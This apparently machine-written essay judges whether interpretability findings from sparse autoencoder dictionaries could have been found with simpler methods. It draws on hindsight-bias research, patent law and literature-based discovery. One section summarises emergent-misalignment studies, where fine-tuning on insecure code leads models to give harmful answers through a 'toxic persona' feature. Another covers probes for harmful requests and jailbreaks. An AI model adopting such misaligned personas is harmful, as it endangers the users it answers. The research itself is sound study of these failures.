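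Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Mandel told some of his jurors about the bias and instructed them to resist it, and he gave others the legal tests that courts had designed against it. Neither approach significantly reduced the effect. Having people explain the opposite result helped somewhat in Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments. Lunney and Johnson got a lower figure when they used decoys, but they could not tell whether this was because respondents didn't know the answer or because three failed alternatives made the problem look harder. In *Patently Non-Obvious II* (2007), Mandel recommends splitting the patent office's decision into two stages, so that people judge the problem before they learn the solution. He describes this, along with a similar proposal for juries, as the only known way to eliminate the effect.

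### How patent law handles the problem

Under section 103 of the US Patent Act, a new invention can be patented only if it would not have been obvious, at a date in the past, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court told judges to establish what the earlier technology contained, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary practitioner was. Judges could also consider outside evidence, such as commercial success, a long-felt need that nobody had met, and the failure of others.

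The outside signs let a court rely on a record of what people did instead of guessing what they would have thought. Lunney and Johnson describe an 1897 case over a small change to the sewing machine. The appeals court admitted that the change now looked very simple, but noted that manufacturers had employed many mechanics for 20 years and none of them had suggested it. The change then went into more than nine million machines.

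Such evidence is strongest when many people have looked. If n skilled people search independently, each with a raising rate R, they all miss with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. At R = 0.10, that is 12% for 20 searchers and 81% for two. Twenty failed searches are therefore fair evidence that an invention was hard to find, but two are very little evidence.

*Graham* warned judges against hindsight, but it also shows how easily knowledge of a discovery can enter the reasoning about whether it was obvious. The patent covered an arrangement of a plough's parts that broke less than earlier designs, and nobody knew all the reasons why when Graham made the invention. His lawyer later suggested that the arrangement let the shank flex along its whole length. The Court replied that a person of ordinary skill, "given the fact" that such flexing was useful, would immediately see what to do. As Lunney and Johnson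 observe, the Court used the invention's own insight against the inventor.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, tried a stricter rule. If an invention combined known elements, a challenger had to point to some teaching, suggestion or motivation that would have led a skilled person to combine them. Critics claimed that this rule produced mistaken verdicts. Mandel's experiments did not show that it did, or that it reduced hindsight bias. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a dispute over a car pedal with an electronic sensor, the Supreme Court refused to apply the rule rigidly. A challenger still needs a reason for the combination, but the reason can come from common sense or market pressure. An invention may also be obvious because it was "obvious to try", meaning that the problem was pressing and a skilled person had only a limited number of known, predictable options.

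KSR's test depends on how many options there were to try. A dataset auditor might routinely check whether two classes of text differ in length, punctuation or topic, so the missing question marks in DeepMind's harmful requests were perhaps obvious to try. It is hard to say the same of the latent for sums of roughly 40 and roughly 50. A critic who argues that a finding was obvious to try should list the other options, because listing only the one that worked just restates the published finding.

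Judge Giles Rich proposed imagining the inventor in a shop with the earlier references hanging on the walls. Lunney and Johnson add that the unhelpful references must hang there too. If someone has already removed them, the remaining step looks trivial.

No court has said how large a step must be to count as non-obvious, and Mandel, in *The Non-Obvious Problem* (2008), blames much of the inconsistency in patent decisions on this. He suggests asking how probable the invention would have been for a person of ordinary skill working on the problem it solves, which is close to a raising rate. He also distinguishes inventions that are hard to think of but easy to make afterwards, such as Post-it notes, from those that anyone can think of but few can achieve, such as an HIV vaccine. In the terms used for dictionaries, Post-it notes have a high confirmation rate and a low raising rate, so showing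 that they are easy to make would not show that they were obvious.

Training in the field does not seem to remove hindsight bias. Tan (2022) argues that evaluators overestimate obviousness most when inventors move into less familiar areas of technology, citing cases in which patent examiners withdrew obviousness rejections after applicants objected.

### BACON and the two columns

With a computer program, anyone can inspect exactly what it received. For Kepler's third law, BACON worked from two columns of numbers, the planets' distances from the sun (D) and their periods (P). Its rules were simple. When two quantities rose together it tried their ratio, when one rose as the other fell it tried their product, and when a quantity stayed constant it reported a law. On the developers' three imaginary planets, the search goes like this:

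| D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program forms the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. Because D²/P rises as D/P falls, the program multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law says.

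Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, argued that choosing what to represent is a large part of discovery, and objected that this hard part was done before BACON started. Its programmers knew Kepler's law, so they could give the program only the planets' distances and periods. Kepler had years of observations and many ideas about what might govern the planets, including a scheme of nested geometric solids, and he had to work out that distance and period were related.

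Langley, Simon and colleagues had already partly answered this. In *Scientific Discovery* (1987), they presented BACON as a model of one component of discovery, finding regularities in data already at hand, and described other programs for other components. Simon also had experimental evidence that finding regularities takes real work. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 people the planetary figures without telling them what the numbers measured. Four found Kepler's law, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's.

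So once the columns are chosen, the remaining search is not trivial, but an able student can do it, and both sides can accept that. The experiment doesn't answer the objection, because the participants were also given only the right two columns. In *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* (1998), Langley reviewed later programs that had contributed to published science and described how much their developers and users had done by framing the problem, choosing the representation, preparing the data and interpreting the output. He treated this as a normal part of using such programs, which seems fair for a working scientist who wants a result. But anyone who wants to credit the result to the program has to discount what each of those human choices contributed. The same applies to the choice of labelled examples when a critic re-derives a finding with a probe.

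### Fish oil, Raynaud's syndrome and time-slicing

Researchers who search medical literature by computer began with the same kind of test and later adopted a better one. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed two groups of papers that rarely cited each other. One reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to fingers and toes, tend to have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clump. The other reported that fish oil reduces both the viscosity and the clumping. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help these patients. In a small controlled trial, DiGiacomo and colleagues (1989) later found that it improved cold tolerance in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease.

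The pattern is easy to automate. If some papers link A to B and others link B to C, but none link A to C, a program can suggest A–C as a hypothesis. This method became known as literature-based discovery, and its developers tested their systems by having them repeat Swanson's finding. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) and Weeber and colleagues (2001) both did this, and Weeber and colleagues also repeated Swanson's link between magnesium and migraine. Both teams used papers published before Swanson's, so the programs could not simply read the answer.

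The developers, however, had read it. A system of this kind needs many settings, such as which terms to discard as too general, which categories of substance to allow, and how to rank the intermediate links. Someone who knows that fish oil should appear near the top can adjust these until it does, or just stop adjusting when it does. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt (2009), in *A New Evaluation Methodology for Literature-Based Discovery Systems*, also criticised the reliance on Swanson's few cases because finding one target doesn't show whether the rest of the output is any good. A program could pass the test by listing 5,000 substances for Raynaud's, including fish oil, but the list would be too long to be useful.

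They advocated time-slicing instead. The tester picks a cut-off date, gives the system only papers from before it, and collects its suggestions for many starting terms. The papers after the cut-off then supply the answers, which are the terms that appear together with a starting term for the first time. The tester can calculate

precision = correct suggestions / all suggestions

recall = correct suggestions / all new links

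The list of 5,000 scores low on precision, and a system that gets one famous case but misses the others scores low on recall. Later authors determine the targets, so the developer cannot choose a convenient one.

Time-slicing has its own faults. Two terms can appear in the same paper without any discovery connecting them. A correct suggestion that nobody has yet published counts as an error, so a system may score well by predicting what researchers will find fashionable. And a developer who keeps adjusting a system against the same later papers is gradually fitting it to known answers. Even so, time-slicing measures how often a system's suggestions turn out right when its developers haven't picked the cases, which repeating Swanson's finding could not measure.

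### What carries over to interpretability

Of these fields, psychology applies most directly, because critics and defenders of dictionaries are making the same kind of judgement that its experiments studied. Smith and colleagues' remark that they could plausibly have found their data flaws without dictionaries is an estimate made in hindsight. If a researcher now puts that chance at 50%, and hindsight has doubled the odds as it did on average for Fischhoff's students, the estimate would have been about 33% beforehand. The 33% is only illustrative, but the direction of the adjustment is reasonably well supported, and conscientiously trying to ignore the answer does not replace it. Collecting forecasts before showing results avoids the need to reconstruct what people would have thought beforehand.

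The outside signs from patent law carry over less well. Few dictionary findings met a long-felt need, and in most cases few skilled people had been looking for them. If a latent reveals a flaw in a dataset that one team had used for a few weeks, very few people had searched the dataset before, and perhaps none of them were looking for flaws. The fact that nobody had noticed something is weak evidence for dictionaries unless their defenders can show who had looked, for how long and with what tools.

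Mandel's probability standard is useful if we also specify what problem the searcher is working on. A searcher asked to "build a probe for harmful intent" has little reason to think of question marks, while one asked to "find out what else distinguishes these two datasets" has much more. A critic who starts from the second problem has therefore already had some help.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over courts because they can repeat the search on the same model weights and dataset with people who haven't heard of the finding. They can also leave the question open until they have done so, whereas a judge has to reach a verdict and can only imagine the person of ordinary skill. Lunney and Johnson's complaint that nobody knows the true value is much weaker when repeated searches can estimate it.

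Time-slicing is harder to apply to interpretability. Medicine produces a steady flow of later papers that are independent of the system under test, but there are few published findings about any one language model, and researchers made many of them with dictionaries. A test that scored methods against those findings would therefore favour dictionaries. A cut-off date is also hard to enforce when the searcher is a language model, because the date has to apply to the model's training text as well as to the papers it is given.

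## What did the re-derivations of dictionary findings have to know in advance?

The published re-derivations relied to very different degrees on the findings they reproduced. Some used little beyond a standard recipe. One took its task, the place in the text to intervene, and most of its criteria for success from the dictionary study it was checking. The more a re-derivation took from the original finding, the less we can learn from it about an unaided search.

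### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 113 datasets, including CoLA, a collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They also examined individual latents. One latent, from a dictionary of about a million, was active on ungrammatical text and separated CoLA's two classes with an AUC of 0.76. They read the sentences that activated it despite being labeled "grammatical" and found that many were bad English, such as "He will can go".

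To estimate how many labels were wrong, the researchers had three large language models judge 1,000 random sentences. The majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. In the dataset's original validation study, native speakers had disagreed with 13%.

Kantamneni and colleagues report that they first found the flaw in CoLA's labels with the dictionary and only later found that logistic regression could also identify it. They trained an ordinary logistic regression on the labels and listed the sentences labelled "grammatical" that it most confidently classed as ungrammatical. Most of these were bad English too, and one sentence ("An example of these substances be tobacco") was in the top five on both this list and the dictionary's.

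The second search needed little prior knowledge of the finding. Training a classifier on a set of labels and then reading its most confident disagreements with them is a common way to clean data, and it doesn't require suspecting a particular flaw. The researchers used their knowledge of the finding to choose CoLA from 113 datasets, which is at most about 7 bits of information, and to look at sentences labelled grammatical rather than those labelled ungrammatical, which is one more bit. Someone who ran the method on every dataset and read the top five disagreements in each direction would need neither hint. They would have to read 1,130 texts, which might take a day or two. Nobody ignorant of the flaw has done this, but ungrammatical sentences are easy to recognise, and I expect most careful readers would notice them.

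The dictionary still had one apparent advantage. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested each classifier on only the mislabelled sentences, the single latent did better than a probe on 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression. But all three were about equally accurate on the corrected labels overall. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a classifier that scores 9 points higher than another on that quarter and the same overall must score about 3 points lower on the rest. A regression with thousands of weights can learn to reproduce the errors in its training labels, but a classifier built on one latent has too few weights to reproduce many of them. The single-latent classifier therefore disagrees with the labels more often, whether they are right or wrong.

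The examples are also a reason for caution about the finding. One of the latent's top five is "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did." Putting the verb phrase first for emphasis is old-fashioned but correct, and another of the five does the same. The vote of the three language models had labelled both sentences ungrammatical, so 25% is probably too high. The regression's five are all plainly bad English. Ten sentences are too few to show which tool is better, but these don't favour the latent.

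### Full stops in machine-written text

The other case is a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Its automatic label, which mentioned statistical data and measurements, did not help explain this. Because punctuation has little to do with content, Kantamneni and colleagues checked how each text ended. ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human texts in a space, so a classifier could do well on this dataset without learning anything about style.

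The re-derivation searched 2.8 million tokens of the Pile. This required no prior suspicion about punctuation, although a reader still had to interpret the result. Of the ten tokens with the highest average scores, six contain a full stop, but the first is a marker for the start of a text and the third is the letter Q. A reader who knows the answer skips these two at once, while anyone else has to decide that they are noise and the full stops are not, and then think to check how the texts in the dataset end. The probe reads only the last token of each text, though, so a user who remembers this might well look there first.

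Kantamneni and colleagues again say that the latent came first, and they concede two advantages to dictionaries. The first is convenience, since a public website, Neuronpedia, already holds labels and example texts for the latents. The second is that a probe can reveal only the single most relevant feature, while a dictionary splits the same information into many latents of varying importance.

The second concession matters more for unaided search. A probe combines all the cues that help predict the class, so the strongest ones top its ranking. If ChatGPT's favourite topics had been the strongest cue and final punctuation only the second or third, the ranking would probably have shown topic words, and the full stops could have gone unnoticed. Reading the latents one by one would still have revealed them. A sceptic could try to fix this by removing the strongest cue from the data, training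 a new probe and ranking again, but Kantamneni and colleagues do not report trying that.

They also list other latents that looked suspicious. On three datasets of news stories sorted by topic, one latent that seemed to track text length reached an AUC of about 0.99. On a dataset about causality, a latent for questions beginning with "Why?" reached 0.95. They report re-derivations only for the grammar and ChatGPT datasets. At least some of the others could probably have been re-derived too, since text length is easy to count, but two successes out of an unstated number of attempts are weak evidence of how often the recipe works.

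### The flaws in DeepMind's data

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind relied on these two cases when they judged that, given more time, they "plausibly could have found" the flaws in their own data without dictionaries. Their harmful requests came from the HarmBench collection and their harmless ones from Alpaca. Besides the question marks, they used the latents to find several formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They removed the formatting differences before training the probes whose results they reported.

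Smith and colleagues point out that this biases the comparison against dictionaries. Without the cleaning, the linear probes would presumably have learned the spurious cues and transferred less well to new data. The probe that reached an AUC of 0.999 on unfamiliar jailbreaks was trained on data that a dictionary had helped to clean.

The DeepMind team never ran a simple method on the uncleaned data. It relies on a citation instead, and its claim is slightly stronger than the one it cites. In the abstract of the conference version, Kantamneni and colleagues write that they could "achieve similar results with simple non-SAE baselines". The DeepMind post cites this as evidence that other methods could have discovered such correlations. The two works share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, so the team knew the details, but someone who reads only the post could easily miss that the simple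 baselines came after the SAE analysis.

DeepMind's data would also have been a harder test for the Pile recipe. The data contained several spurious cues at once, and the recipe shows only the strongest. The question marks occurred in the harmless requests, so they would have lowered the probe's score. Someone reading the highest-scoring tokens, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, would have missed them without also reading the lowest-scoring ones. The team's guess could still be right, especially since it allowed for extra time and manual reading, but the two published cases support it less than the citation suggests.

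### Gender in the Bias in Bios task

The best-known baseline of this kind, a probe in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), did not involve finding anything. Marks and colleagues trained it to tell nurses from professors using short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios collection, selected so that gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced test data, where gender did not predict profession, the probe was right 63% of the time.

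They then applied a method called SHIFT, which finds the latents that contribute most to the classifier's decisions. A person reads these latents and marks the ones irrelevant to the task, and SHIFT removes those from the computation. An optional final step trains the classifier a little further. Removing the gender latents and doing the extra training raised accuracy to 93%, the same as a probe trained on balanced data.

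A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reached a similar figure by deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies before training the probe. It also repeated parts of the original experiment. Below, "embedding latents" are those at the start of the model, where activations depend only on the token, and the "worst group" is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

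| Method | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data, no correction | 63% | – |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 76% |
| Only the 10 embedding latents removed | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the 45 other latents removed | 84% | 58.5% |
| Latents removed, then extra training | 93% | – |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 4 | 86.5% | – |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
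| Balanced training data | 93% | – |

The critic, whose baseline deleted words, had to know in advance that gender was the unwanted cue. So did Marks and colleagues, who had built the biased selection around it. Marks says he isn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering spurious correlations, and that the experiment impressed him because it removed a known cue without labelled examples to isolate it. Deleting words also removes the cue without such examples. The charge of hindsight against the baseline therefore fails here, because it did the same task as the dictionary with the same knowledge.

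The baseline's choice of layer looks questionable. Its 93.7% comes from a probe on layer 1, but Marks and colleagues put theirs on layer 4, where deleting words gives 86.5%, slightly less than removing latents. Anyone in the situation the task is meant to represent has only biased data, so they can't compare layers by their accuracy on balanced data. An early layer is a reasonable choice because later ones may contain more information about gender inferred from context, but the post gives no reason for choosing it. Even 86.5% is far above 63%, though, and the post mainly concludes that if deleting a few words gives most of the improvement, Bias in Bios is too easy to show what SHIFT can do.

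### Which beliefs a late baseline should change

After the DeepMind post, Marks discussed three baselines that had matched dictionaries: semantic search in an experiment where teams looked for a model's hidden objective, the probe that revealed the full stops, and the deletion of gendered words. He thinks the kind of baseline determines how much each one counts against the dictionary result and how much it counts against interpretability in general.

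The semantic search counted almost entirely against interpretability, because it showed that understanding training data without looking inside the model is easier than he had thought. The probe for full stops mainly shifted credit within interpretability. He counts a probe as interpretability only if someone examines what its direction responds to, rather than just using it to classify texts. By that rule, ranking the Pile's tokens was interpretability, but using logistic regression to list CoLA's doubtful labels in the same paper was not.

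Marks treats the known defects of dictionaries differently. He thinks poor reconstructions and blurry latents should lower people's opinion only of dictionaries, and only if they had expected better. He had seen dictionaries as a sophisticated form of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms, but he acknowledged that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation had to revise their views more.

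Those who replied mostly accepted his scheme. Conmy, who co-wrote the post, said he had become more sceptical of interpretability as a whole and had moved most of his work elsewhere. He added that dictionaries were still underperforming relative to the field's investment in them. Rajamanoharan largely agreed with both of Marks's lessons, but thought that methods that don't use a model's internals might in future no longer be good enough to explain its behaviour. He advised trying strong baselines on every new project and getting excited only when interpretability helps with problems that seem hard for those baselines. Another commenter doubted that the problem Marks cares about most, removing an unwanted cue without data that isolates it, would arise often in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

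Marks's scheme doesn't account for what the baseline's user already knew. Deleting gendered words deserves full weight because both methods started from the same knowledge, but the probe for full stops deserves it only as a way of checking for a suspected flaw. Rajamanoharan's advice would avoid this problem if researchers followed it literally, because they can't use a result that doesn't exist yet when they run a baseline at the start of a project.

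### Planning a rhyme

The remaining cases concern mechanisms inside models, where no one can simply read the data. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The "rabbit" latent was active at the line break. When they suppressed it, the model tended to choose a different ending and build the line differently, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of comparing the hunger to a starving rabbit. They could also insert a word that neither rhymed nor fitted, such as "green", and the model would write a line that led towards it.

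Anthropic's team had expected a different result. According to its announcement of the work, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the team thought Claude wrote word by word and attended to the rhyme only at the end of the line, and it had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

So the team had considered the hypothesis of planning before anyone looked at a latent, if only as something to refute. Others had considered it too. *Anticipation in LLMs*, an essay online by April 2024, asks whether GPT-3 and GPT-4 think ahead and names rhymed poetry as a case where doing so would be easy and useful. Its author noticed a couplet by GPT-3 in which "with" near the end of a line seemed to prepare for the rhyme "you". The author thanks Adam Jermyn for comments, and someone of that name co-wrote the Anthropic study. Three groups also reported in 2024 that particular models represent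 something about text they have yet to write, though not in poetry.

The essay's author looked for a prompt that would prove anticipation and didn't find one. GPT-4 failed at tasks where looking ahead should help, such as unscrambling "broke he saw the", and in the poems the second word of a rhyming pair usually fitted the theme less well than the first. The author concluded that recent models could probably write surprisingly sophisticated text without anticipation. Here a person had raised the right hypothesis without a dictionary, and the easy method, a prompt, could not confirm it. In the usual account of the hindsight asymmetry, a dictionary supplies the hypothesis and an easy method can then confirm it.

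A cheap method that could confirm it arrived after the Anthropic study. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, took ten families of rhyming words, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ain", and had a language model write 105 first lines for each. For any two families they calculated a steering vector:

s = 1.5 × (average activation on lines ending in family 2 − average activation on lines ending in family 1)

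They took these averages at a single token near the end of the first line, using 85 lines per family. They then gave a model one of the remaining lines from family 1, added s to the model's activations at that same token, and let it write the second line. If the model had stored nothing there that affected the rhyme, adding s should have had no predictable effect. In 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, this steering usually produced the new rhyme about as often as the models rhymed correctly without it. The exceptions were a few models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

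To test whether the models also prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. It chose a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, so the middle of the line was already leading towards that rhyme. Steering a model towards another rhyme also changed the middle of the line to suit it. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", for example, a model steered towards "-ight" wrote about something soaring "bathed in a golden light" instead of joy that "will sing".

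Maar and colleagues took from the earlier result the ideas that rhyme was worth testing, that the plan would be present by the end of the first line, and that the words in between would depend on it. They did not need to know about the rabbit example or which words the model would consider. They describe their design as inspired by the earlier result, and one of them, Callum McDougall, was an author of both papers. Nobody involved claimed that this was an unaided discovery. On the project's page at Manifund, a research funding site, the applicants presented it as a way to put numbers on Anthropic's single example. Nanda, who had given the project some supervision, wrote there that it was nice to validate that very simple techniques could reproduce results from very fancy ones.

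An unaided searcher might not have needed many of those hints. The essay on anticipation had already picked out rhyme, and the end of the first line is a natural place to look for a plan for the second. Steering by average differences was also available, since Maar and colleagues took the method from a 2024 study of how models refuse requests. By a generous count, the borrowed choices come to only a few bits. The compute for all 23 models cost 600 to 800 dollars, whereas training a cross-layer transcoder for a single modest model takes days on an expensive processor. A team that wanted to show that models do not plan could have run this experiment in 2024 and been proved wrong, as Anthropic's team was. As far as Maar and colleagues know, however, no one had studied planning in poetry this way before Lindsey and colleagues did.

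The simpler method also confirms a slightly weaker claim. The essay describes how a model might appear to plan without doing so. After a line ending in "true", it may favour words that typically precede "you" because lines with those endings follow each other in its training data. Steering on the last word of the first line could work by changing which word the model treats as the one to rhyme with, and the rest of the line might follow from these correlations. A latent for "rabbit", which people can suppress or replace with "green", is harder to explain this way. Maar and colleagues also tested steering towards specific words, but their definition of planning requires only that a stored representation of the goal influences the words leading up to it. It is debatable whether that counts as planning in the essay's sense.

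They also learned things that the dictionary study could not have shown. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the line break, where Anthropic had found the plan, had a pronounced effect in only two sizes of Google's Gemma models. Testing only the published location would have missed the effect in most models. In Gemma 2 9B, they traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Changing these two alone recovered 59% to 93% of the effect in four examples. When they steered models towards a different answer to a question, the choice between "a" and "an" changed before the answer appeared.

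### Emergent misalignment

The last case is not really a re-derivation. In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Several groups then wanted to know what had changed inside these models.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues posted *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* on 13 June 2025. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, until it showed emergent misalignment, sorted its answers into misaligned and aligned, and subtracted the average activations for the aligned answers from the average for the misaligned ones. Removing the resulting direction from the model's activations greatly reduced the misbehaviour, and it did the same in models fine-tuned on different data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues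 at OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* on 18 June. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, and found several latents for what they called misaligned personas. A "toxic persona" latent controlled the misbehaviour most strongly.

The two papers appeared five days apart, too close together for either group to have built its study on the other's publication, and they share no authors. The simple method came out first. Both groups started from the behaviour that Betley and colleagues had described, and both needed a way to tell misaligned answers from aligned ones. Both took these inputs from the earlier discovery of the behaviour, which involved no dictionary, not from each other. If near-simultaneous discovery is evidence that a finding did not depend on one tool, this is a fairly good example.

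Both methods found something inside the model that controls the behaviour, but subtracting averages yields a direction whose only description is the label the researchers used to sort the answers, in this case "misaligned". The OpenAI team could look up the other texts on which its latent was active, and these included the words of morally dubious characters. This suggested that fine-tuning had strengthened a type of character the model had already learned from its training data. A user of the average-difference method could form the same idea by reading the model's answers or by running the direction over a large text collection, much as Kantamneni and colleagues did with their probe, but they would have to think of taking that extra step.

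### The inputs by case

The bits in the table are upper limits that assume a searcher would have been equally likely to pick any of the 113 datasets.

| Dictionary finding | Cheap method | What came from knowing the answer | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in CoLA | Logistic regression, reading its confident disagreements with the labels | Which dataset to examine (up to 7 bits) and which label to doubt (1 bit) | Later, by the same team |
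| Full stops at the end of ChatGPT's texts | Logistic regression, ranking tokens from the Pile | Which dataset to examine (up to 7 bits) and which entries in the ranking to take seriously | Later, by the same team |
| Question marks and formatting in DeepMind's data | None tried | – | – |
| Removal of gender from Bias in Bios | Deleting gendered words | Nothing that the dictionary's users did not also know, except perhaps which layer to use | Later, by a critic |
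| Rhyme planning | Steering by average differences | The task, roughly where the plan is held, and what to measure | Later, with one author in common |
| Persona latents in emergent misalignment | Direction from average differences | Nothing, since both groups started from a known behaviour | Five days earlier, by a separate group |

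## Does the record of the dictionaries benefit from hindsight too?

Not knowing the answer in advance counts in the dictionary user's favour, but it doesn't make the first search a fair test of the method. Readers usually hear about a latent only after someone has picked it out of thousands or millions as worth publishing. Unless that person also reports what else they looked at, readers can't tell whether the method is reliable or the find was lucky.

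### The choices behind a published latent

Before anyone saw the latent for the question marks in DeepMind's data, the team had chosen two sets of requests to compare, a layer of the model, and a dictionary. It then looked for the latents that best separated the two sets, worked out what they responded to, and reported the ones that mattered. People who study a model's inner workings also choose the prompt, such as the couplet about the carrot, and the token to examine.

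None of these choices requires knowing the finding, but a researcher who sees nothing of interest can try another layer, prompt or ranking, and may then publish only the attempt that worked. Lindsey and colleagues were unusually open about this, reporting that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Without such a figure, readers can infer little about the raising rate from a success. If a dictionary has a 2% chance of raising something worth publishing and fifty teams each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A successful team's paper would read much the same if the rate were 90%.

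Selection also happens inside a single dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000,000 latents, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of being misleadingly neat, meaning that its top examples seem to share a concept it doesn't track. The dictionary will then have about 100 such latents. Someone who reads 50 latents at random has a 0.5% chance of seeing one, but if they read the 50 neatest, all 50 could be misleading unless enough genuine latents are equally neat. If 900 genuine latents are equally neat, one in ten of the neat latents is misleading.

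The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, but a million latents is realistic. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) used public dictionaries with 32,768 latents for each of the 32 layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, or 1,048,576 in all. At the same rate, Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would have about 3,400 misleading latents.

Ranking latents by an outcome such as clicks creates the same problem. If a million latents varied independently and had nothing to do with clicks, the strongest correlation between any latent and clicks would still be roughly 0.15 in a sample of 1,000 headlines, and over 0.4 in a sample of 100. Testing the selected latents on fresh headlines removes most of this error, especially if the researcher fixed the selection rule in advance.

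### Neat labels from untrained networks

Nobody knows how often misleading patterns occur, but a control experiment shows that a good label score doesn't rule them out. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia, a public family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained dictionaries on copies of these models with random weights, which were either the weights from before training or random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.

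A language model then labelled 100 latents from each dictionary. To score a label, the team showed a language model passages with certain tokens marked and had it use the label to judge whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The random networks scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model the scores overlapped.

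The labels did carry some meaning. When the team fed the model a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation, the scores fell to near chance. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, and a latent can track that. The latents from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average label scores don't show whether dictionaries learn anything extra from trained models.

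How much this matters depends on the finding. A latent for full stops would expose the flaw in the ChatGPT dataset even if it came from an untrained network, because the flaw is in the texts. Counting punctuation might have been enough to find it. But a latent's neat label is no evidence of what a model has learned if a similar latent appears in an untrained model. To support a claim about learning, the researcher needs an intervention, such as suppressing "rabbit", or a comparison with a random network.

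### Concepts credited to the wrong model

Some errors come from the training objective, and even a careful reading of the latents would not reveal them. One example arose when researchers used a crosscoder to find out what chat training adds to a model. The crosscoder gives each latent one activation, f, and two directions, one for the base model and one for the chat model. If the base direction has length zero, the latent appears to represent a concept that only the chat model has.

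Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained one on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and got 3,176 latents of this kind. Most were not specific to the chat model. The cause was the sparsity penalty, which for each latent is

λ × f × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

This penalty can produce a false "chat-only" latent in two ways. Minder and colleagues call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength c in the base model, and the crosscoder represents it there with a direction of length b. With f set to 1 for simplicity, the part of the loss that depends on b is

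(c − b)² + λb

which is smallest at b = c − λ/2, or at b = 0 if c is less than λ/2. So a concept that is weak in the base model but present there can end up with no base direction at all.

The other is latent decoupling. A single shared latent with directions of length 1 in both models adds a penalty of λ × f × 2. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are active together add λ × f × 1 each, for the same total. The penalty therefore does not favor one shared latent over two that each look specific to one model.

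To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well a scaled copy of each latent's chat direction accounted for the base model's activations, including the part that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. They divided the result by the same measurement for the chat model. A ratio near zero means that the concept really is specific to the chat model.

The proposed fix is BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents across a batch of texts and has no penalty on length. Using two latents instead of a shared one now takes up two of those places rather than one. Most of the chat-only latents from this version passed the test, including latents for false information, personal questions to the model and several kinds of refusal. The method therefore remained usable, but a list of new concepts published from the first version would have been mostly wrong. The penalty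 had distorted the criterion for choosing latents, which was a base direction of zero length.

### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues stress-tested the claims of *Scaling Monosemanticity* and reproduced its basic results on Llama. A latent in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened it, the model named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita.

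They then examined other latents. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" where it would have written "coffin". Another, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, did not respond to the word "coffee" by itself but did respond to "cup of poison". A latent labelled as references to climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

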